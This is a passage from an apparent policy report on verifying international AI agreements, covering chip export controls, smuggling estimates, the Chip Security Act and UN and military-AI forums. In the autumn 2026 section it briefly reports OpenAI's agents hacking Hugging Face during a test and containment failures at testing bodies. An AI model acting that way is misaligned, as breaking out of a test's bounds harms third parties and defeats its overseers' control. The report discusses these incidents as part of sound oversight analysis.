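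In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. This is a good sign of METR's independence, since it needs Anthropic's cooperation for future work. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A false statement in such a filing can lead to legal liability, which makes the filing a stronger commitment than anything in the accord.

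Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to take much of the assessment on trust. Readers know METR's estimate, but they cannot repeat the analysis, judge how strongly the hidden evidence supports the estimate, or tell whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion about the cause.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger. But the company also decided what to remove, and the same evidence could embarrass it or help its competitors. METR has the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which guards against the worst abuse but does not let anyone outside the two organisations check the findings.

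A public authority could fill that gap by reading the full version in confidence. The EU's AI Office could try to obtain the evidence under Article 91, although Anthropic might argue that details of its internal research are irrelevant to whether its models comply with the AI Act. CAISI and AISI could only ask Anthropic for the evidence.

Negotiated access also depends on the developer's consent. METR could examine Anthropic because Anthropic agreed, but a developer with more to hide can refuse, limit the questions or end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. Even if METR had discovered an immediate danger, it could not have ordered Anthropic to stop a training run. Under an international agreement, private evaluators could still do much of the technical work, as long as a national authority could compel access and act on their findings.

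## Tracking AI chips through export-control agencies

The US government has legal powers over the chips used to train frontier models, although no American law lets officials demand a model for testing. These powers come from export control, the rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies these rules to products with both civilian and military uses.

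Tracking AI chips through export controls is the closest thing governments already do to AI arms control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike the American and British AI testing bodies, it can refuse licences, send officers to inspect goods abroad, and help prosecutors imprison smugglers.

### How the bureau controls a chip

An exporter first has to classify the product. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code, and for AI chips the main test is arithmetic. Rules from October 2023 control any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more on this measure:

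total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs at most about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832 under the formula. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip for China that scores about 2,400. In April 2025, the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 despite its low score.

The exporter then applies for a licence, which usually covers one transaction and names the goods, the buyer and any intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Licenses Under the Export Administration Regulations*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts about 30,500 applications in the calendar year, which took an average of 62 days to process. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China, but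 since January 2026 it has reviewed applications for some of these chips case by case, if the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production (Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*).

After delivery, an officer may visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there. In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 1,786 of these visits and 54 checks before shipment, across 73 countries. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of them.

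Officers cannot visit a Chinese company without help from China's commerce ministry, which for years was slow to arrange visits. In October 2022, BIS announced that it could put a company on its Unverified List if a check had not happened within 60 days, and on the much stricter Entity List after another 60. According to testimony by Kurland (2024), a senior enforcement official, BIS listed 31 parties in China in 2023 for failing to schedule checks in time. Completed checks in China rose sharply, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reported, and BIS credited the new policy.

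In that episode, the threat of losing trade got American officers into Chinese companies without a treaty, which is encouraging for anyone designing an AI agreement. But those companies wanted to keep buying American goods. The same threat would have much less effect on a secret laboratory that already had its chips.

The last step is punishment. BIS investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies in fiscal year 2025, though many of these cases concerned goods other than chips, such as guns bound for Mexico. In the biggest chip case, brought in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

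### Twenty-five officials abroad

Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He was asking for money, but the numbers support his complaint. The table gives his figures for the enforcement unit and Mondaq's figures for the whole bureau (*BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*).

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
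|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The overseas posts seem to have grown already. The bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page, which is probably older, lists eleven officers, two of them in Beijing.

By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped about 7 million chips of its two latest generations, according to a company disclosure cited by Epoch AI. If half of them went abroad, each of the 25 officials would have 140,000 chips to follow, in addition to other controlled goods such as aircraft parts and laboratory equipment.

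In the staffing estimate for a treaty covering 200 data centres, quarterly visits to the 180 smaller sites would take 6,480 inspector-days a year. If the 25 officials each managed 42 field days a year, as the nuclear inspectors do, they would have 1,050 days, enough for about 16% of those visits. Sixty-five officials could make about 42% of the visits, and neither group would have time left for the 20 largest sites.

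### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The chips are scattered among many owners, but if they were all linked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in four to five days.

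Epoch AI's figure blends two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to about 530,000 on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each sells, which gave about 700,000.

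The assumption about detection matters most and has the weakest support. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and used a range of 10% to 80%. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year. Because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

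Two cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. One is the Super Micro case, in which the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A treaty inspectorate would investigate a gap like this, which journalists found by comparing imports with Nvidia's count. The gap of about 50,000 chips does not prove smuggling, since the chips could be in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look.

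#### The December hearing

Nvidia had long played down chip smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes it is happening (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

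Huang also said that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is investigating too (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). One Republican senator wants the Commerce Department to release the letters that would show what the department told Nvidia (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

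His testimony matters for policy because the largest AI chip maker can no longer argue that existing checks are keeping its products out of China. It adds little to the estimates of how many chips are missing.

### The chip-location bills

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to show that their chips have stayed at their intended destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor.

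The committee's text would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The Secretary would choose the mechanism, and any one of these would be enough: a feature that makes the chip signal its location, a statement from the company, or a periodic audit at the buyer's site.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. This is a good objection, because a smuggler who knows the audit date can borrow enough servers to fill the racks. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long for a technology that changes so quickly.

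By December, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on the day of the hearing (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill on 8 December. It takes language from the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), so some details may differ from the March text. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip sales to countries such as China, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026)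 reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass all three within days.

#### Objections from chip makers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies including Nvidia and AMD, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also argued against rushing to legislate security features it considers complex and costly, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

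Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and trained physicist who cosponsored the act, said company representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But in December 2025 the company had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). Ansari's hardware survey also rated location checks based on signal delay as feasible in the near term.

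The industry's stronger objection is that nobody has tested these features against a determined opponent. A smuggler could disconnect the chip. The lost connection would give BIS reason to suspect a problem, but a chip in a secure data centre with no outside connection would look the same.

Tracking a chip's location also doesn't identify who is using it. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). US rules generally permit this, and even a perfect tracker would show those chips in their approved locations.

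#### Objections from China

Beijing condemned the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It also objects on security grounds. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a hidden "back door", citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had one.

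China's suspicion is reasonable whether or not the H20 contained a backdoor. A tracker required by American law would be an American sensor inside a Chinese data centre, and it would lack the joint design that might make a treaty's monitoring devices acceptable to both sides.

### Whether such an agency could serve an agreement

Sales records would probably be BIS's most useful contribution. BIS can require exporters to keep these records and hand them over, so an inspectorate could compare the number of chips shipped to a country with the number the country declares. If sellers had shipped 100,000 H100s and the country declared 93,000, the missing 7,000 could perform 10²⁵ operations in 41 days. Before counting and sealing chips on site, inspectors would already know how large a gap they had to explain.

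Those records cover only one direction of trade. BIS does not license sales inside the United States, so it could tell China very little about American data centres. It also does not know how many chips Chinese factories make. China has had its own export-control law since 2020, but both governments would also have to collect domestic sales figures to compile a complete inventory.

A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers, and it might lose its access to legal chips. An agreement would therefore need some form of amnesty for chips bought before it took effect, which American politicians would find very hard to defend. Without an amnesty, up to a third of China's computing power could go undeclared, and the treaty would begin with false declarations.

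A strict export ban can also reduce what inspectors know. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips in China during the roughly three months when the H20 was banned. Agencies have addresses for licensed buyers and can require them to accept visits, but they have no address on file for grey-market buyers, who have no reason to cooperate. The ban may still have reduced the total number of chips reaching China, so this drawback does not prove that the policy failed.

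Cutting off the supply of chips could also penalize a state for breaking an agreement, but only if that state still receives them. If the United States has already stopped sales to China to keep its lead, it can't withhold them when China breaks a rule. To use export licences as an incentive, the United States would have to promise to approve them as long as China complied. Recent policy changes make that promise hard to believe. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, lifted the restriction in July, and loosened its policy on more powerful chips the following January. Eleven months later, Congress was about to tighten that policy.

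The greatest difficulty is that BIS serves national aims. The law requires it to report to Congress each year on how its controls affect American technological leadership. The Senate called its hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage", and Scott said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Supporters of the Chip Security Act promote location checks as a way to deny computing power to adversaries, for example in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. These may be sensible aims for a national agency, but a Chinese official would have no reason to accept BIS's word on whether China had kept an agreement.

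BIS could therefore supply records to a verifier and enforce the rules on American companies, but it should not do the verifying. Its officers would bring valuable experience to a treaty inspectorate, provided they left the bureau before joining.

### The multilateral export-control groups

Governments also coordinate their controls through four informal groups. Each group agrees on lists of sensitive goods, which its members apply through their own laws.

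| Group | Goods covered | Members | China a member? | Russia a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use technology, including electronics | 42 | No | Yes |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear materials and equipment | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and large drones | 35 | No | Yes |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | 43 | No | No |

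All four multilateral export-control regimes decide by consensus, and none has inspectors. The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural regime for controlling AI chips, but any member can block a change to its lists, and Russia has had a strong incentive to do so since the West imposed sanctions over Ukraine. The United States and several allies have therefore adopted some newer controls, such as those on quantum computers, directly in national law. BIS told Congress that its partners' controls still differ from its own, particularly on chipmaking equipment.

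Allies have found it easier to cooperate on enforcement. The United States has set up arrangements with the G7, with Japan and South Korea, and with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*. These arrangements can help investigators trace shell companies across borders. But China would have little more reason to trust a group of American allies as a verifier than to trust BIS alone.

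The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the more useful model because its members control exports while a separate body, the IAEA, checks how buyers use the goods. Since 1992 they have agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless the IAEA inspects all of that state's nuclear material. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would divide these roles in much the same way for AI chips.

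In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the nuclear group exempted India from its rule, although India has nuclear weapons and has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had joined the group in 2004, which shows that rivals can belong to the same suppliers' group. If a chip group also worked by consensus and admitted China, China could veto new controls on itself. If the group excluded China, the Chinese government would probably treat it as a cartel.

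## Assigning tasks to the United Nations and existing treaty organisations

The export-control groups either exclude China or give every member a veto. Governments that want a body open to both the United States and China usually turn to the United Nations, which already hosts several processes on AI. Most of these processes can only advise, and none was set up to verify a security agreement.

### Who does what today

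The table also covers some groups outside the UN. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, the G7 is a group of seven large democracies, and the network of AI institutes links national testing bodies such as AISI and CAISI.

| Function | Who does part of it | Who has held back | Who lacks the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules | G7 and OECD, through voluntary codes | Parties to the conventional weapons convention, who have not decided whether new rules will be binding | UN scientific panel, Global Dialogue |
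| Collect declarations | OECD, from companies that volunteer | – | UN scientific panel, network of institutes |
| Monitor | OECD, from news reports; UN scientific panel, from research | – | All of them, for chips and training runs |
| Inspect | Nobody | Security Council, which could create an inspectorate; the IAEA's head, who opposes global control of AI | IAEA and OPCW, outside nuclear and chemical matters |
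| Evaluate models | Network of institutes | – | UN scientific panel |
| Judge compliance | Nobody | Security Council | All the others |
| Respond to breaches | Nobody | Security Council | All the others |

#### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The founding resolution limits both to non-military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

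The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released its preliminary report there. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. At the meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network for building countries' skills, and an initiative on environmental transparency, none of which involves checking what a data centre computes.

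The panel could still help set rules. A compute threshold needs regular revision, and governments would accept a new figure more easily if scientists from many countries had estimated how fast training was becoming more efficient. But the panel has no right to company data, so it could not, for instance, demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

#### The Security Council

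The 15-member Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every member state. It can also create inspection bodies. In 1991 it set up a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, and Iraq, having just lost a war, had to accept it. The United States and China could each veto a similar commission for AI. Since its first meeting on AI in July 2023, the Council has mostly held briefings and debates.

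#### The network of AI institutes

Nine countries and the European Union formed the network in 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have run joint tests, including one on AI agents in 2025, partly to learn how small differences in method change results. An international laboratory would need this work because rival governments will dispute any score that depends on who ran the test.

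The network has no power to obtain models, so its members rely on whatever access they have in their own countries. When the White House interrupted AISI's access in September 2026, one founding member was withholding models from another. China is not a member.

#### The OECD and the G7

In October 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since early 2025, the OECD has collected and published companies' reports on how they follow the code. These reports are the closest thing to an international declaration system for AI, but they describe companies' practices, not their chips or training runs, and no inspector checks them.

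The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers news reports and uses AI to label them as incidents or hazards. One entry, *US and Russia Block Progress on International Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2026), consists of a machine-written summary of an article about diplomacy and a warning not to treat the information as the organisation's official view. The monitor helps spot trends, but it can only find incidents the press has already reported.

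#### China's proposed organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. China presented it as a way to coordinate standards and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. The proposal did not include inspections. China would at least be a member, but the current US government would almost certainly stay out. If the organisation developed alongside the network of institutes, there could be two sets of standards and tests, each without one of the two leading AI powers.

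### The autumn 2026 campaign for an international institution

Pressure for a stronger body grew before the General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. On 16 September, AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate to succeed Guterres, whose term ends in December, wanted governments to regulate AI much as they do nuclear arms.

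#### The leaders' call of 21 September

Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), which makes three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

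The leaders worded their call cautiously, asking states to explore an institution rather than negotiate one. The phrase "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. The call does not name a body to judge violations or a penalty for them.

The published text carried 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The list stayed open, and some later reports gave higher country totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission, while Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave 22 countries. Both counts add up to the original 22 signatures, so they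 don't show that anyone else had joined.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. Russia was also missing. None of the 20 countries is home to the companies that build the most capable models, but the group has some power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the European Commission can enforce the EU's AI Act.

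Not all non-signatories were opposed. That week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. Aguirre reports that President Macron of France pressed for stronger controls in New York on 22 September. On the same day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

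#### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The scientific panel had warned on the Monday that safeguards were "unravelling", after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. On the Wednesday, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also spoke. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had reported that Amodei and Delangue would join remotely.

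Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and Amodei said that badly managed AI could put all of humanity at risk. By Aguirre's account, the executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents. Their support matters because help from chemical companies made it easier to agree on chemical weapons inspections. But supporting these measures did not commit the executives to anything. A day earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released models that AISI had not been allowed to test.

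Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted each country to act on its own by licensing AI developers, holding executives criminally liable, and barring from its market any company that fails to meet safety rules. Governments could do most of this without waiting for a new institution, but these measures would not show them what another state was training in secret.

#### The scientists' letter of 13 October

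About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then asked for an international body with a narrower job. Their open letter, described in Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), concerns models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, but urged organisations to adopt strict standards immediately while governments worked on a formal regime.

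Of all the proposals that autumn, this one would be the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet without reading the model's weights or the company's training code. AISI's July incident showed that someone should make this check. The rule would also apply to testing bodies, which have had their own containment failures.

The registry would be harder to run. Its founders would have to define "significant incident", set a deadline for reports, and decide who may read them before publication. Companies would be reluctant to describe flaws that attackers could still use, which may be why the scientists said that the registry should *eventually* become public. Without a legal duty to report, the registry would also depend on the same goodwill that the letter described as insufficient.

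Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. He may be right about the incidents, but industries commonly use shared standards to prevent engineering failures, so this is a weak reason to oppose containment standards. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but only if they put those models on the European market.

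#### What followed in November

The Security Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. A Microsoft executive told the Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also spoke, and in the title of her speech she called for keeping every weapon and method of war within the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

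The next day, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft endorses the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI and development but contains nothing on verification.

The opponents included countries, such as Norway, that had supported the leaders' call two months earlier. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, on behalf of the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before real discussions had begun there. The vote is therefore weak evidence of opposition to a UN role. It shows that governments that want international oversight will still vote against a text if they distrust its sponsor or the way it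 reached them.

### Why opponents reject a global body

American officials mainly object on grounds of sovereignty. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, American diplomats said that the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty by determining the future of AI. In the November committee vote, the United States also complained that the Russian draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

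The sovereignty argument is weak against a treaty, because a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. The United States has accepted foreign inspectors at its missile plants and chemical sites under treaties it agreed to. The argument is stronger against rules made by majority vote in the General Assembly, where 193 states have one vote each and only a few of them build frontier models. A treaty that gave the leading AI states a larger say would address part of this concern, but it would leave other states with less influence.

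Developing countries have different concerns. Cuba said in the November debate that developing countries needed a real role in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. A verification body funded and staffed by rich countries would probably meet similar complaints.

### Military AI

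Governments discuss military AI in separate forums because the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue are not allowed to deal with it. The most advanced talks concern autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

#### The conventional weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. A review conference five years later agreed only to continue talks, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

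The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a midweek count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, includes states that are only open to negotiations.

The proposal failed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. After negotiating into the early hours of 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Once it is drafted, they will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

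Reactions to the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons differed. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026).

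Both sides have reasonable arguments. The experts can now draft a text instead of only exchanging views. But Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the parties have postponed until 2028 the disputed question of whether the text will be legally binding.

#### General Assembly resolutions

Proposals on military AI do much better where a majority is enough. In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, a resolution on AI in the military domain passed by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and another on the risks of building AI into the command of nuclear weapons passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A text on autonomous weapons also won broad support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

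These resolutions recommend action but do not bind anyone. The first led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting devoted to the subject. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information, and reached no consensus. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The United States, whose forces had used an AI system to help identify targets in Iran a few months earlier, did not attend.

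China voted for the resolution, attended the June meeting, and supported a new UN process, but Just Security expects it to be cautious about rules that would limit its own forces. Most states at the meeting wanted a permanent forum open to every country, and many favoured a UN working group. The Assembly's disarmament committee meets in October, a month before the weapons convention's conference, so its members had to choose between starting a process that might duplicate the expert group's work and waiting another year.

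#### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, which are held outside the UN and include companies and researchers as well as governments. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kenya will host the next one in Nairobi in April 2027.

The summits produce voluntary declarations. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed that year's text. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* names China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the military powers that refused, although Russia had not been invited. The United States once led a similar declaration of its own but has suspended that work.

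The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the hesitation as a "prisoner's dilemma" (Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*). Two rivals might both be safer if neither let machines choose targets. But each fears that it will lose a war if it holds back and the other does not, so both go ahead. Verification could change this by letting each side see that the other had held back, but rules on AI-enabled weapons are the hardest to verify.

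### What consensus rules do

The weapons convention takes decisions by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement or, as happened in November, stop the others from starting to negotiate. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real governments influence one another, and a small state rarely blocks a text alone, but the example shows why drafters weaken their wording to satisfy the last few objectors.

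Consensus rules also let governments oppose a proposal without saying so in public. If Russia is certain to block it, other military powers can stay quiet and get the same result.

Countries that want stronger rules can leave a forum that requires consensus. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on landmines wrote their own treaty outside the weapons convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

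A landmine ban can save lives in the countries that accept it, so it was reasonable to adopt one that some states would not join. An AI security agreement without the United States and China would miss most of the training runs it was meant to control. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make Washington and Moscow more willing to join a new UN process on military AI, since they could block the outcome. That seems sensible for early talks, because a treaty cannot bind the leading states without their consent anyway. But once the treaty is in force, its daily decisions need a different rule, because under consensus a state suspected of a violation could veto its own inspection.

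### Why none of these bodies has inspectors

Inspectors need binding commitments to check states against, and states have made none about frontier AI so far. The G7 code of conduct and the summit declarations are voluntary. Existing laws of war bind armies that use AI, but they set no limits on chips or training runs that an inspector could measure.

The legal right to enter data centres is also missing. A General Assembly resolution cannot compel a country to admit inspectors, and the institutes in the network have no authority outside their own countries. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons would not necessarily provide for inspectors either, because the weapons convention has never had an inspectorate for any of the arms it restricts.

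The UN has begun to gather expertise. In June 2026 its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva for research, dialogue and training. The centre could run trial inspections, as negotiators did before the chemical weapons treaty, if states or companies volunteered sites.

### Extending an existing organisation or founding a new one

The IAEA and the OPCW have much of what an AI inspectorate would need, including trained inspectors, legal immunities, confidentiality rules, and experience with reluctant hosts. Extending one of them looks quicker than creating a new body, but neither has asked to take on this role. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, would rather deal directly with leading AI companies. The OPCW has studied AI mainly as a tool for its own work and as a possible aid to designing poisons. It held a conference on the subject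 in Rabat in October 2024.

Their treaties would also make it hard to give them this work. The IAEA's Statute confines it to atomic energy, and an amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of its roughly 180 members, or about 120 governments, have accepted it. In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but 25 years later too few had ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is even harder to amend, because a single negative vote at the amendment conference can defeat a change.

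The IAEA's size is another problem. The inspection plan for 200 data centres described in an earlier section needs 239 inspectors, which would increase the agency's inspection force by about two-thirds. Because the agency's budget is flat, the new work might take money from nuclear safeguards. The agency's disputes with governments would also carry over to AI verification. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in 2025, and a government that distrusts the agency's nuclear reports would have little reason to believe its reports on AI.

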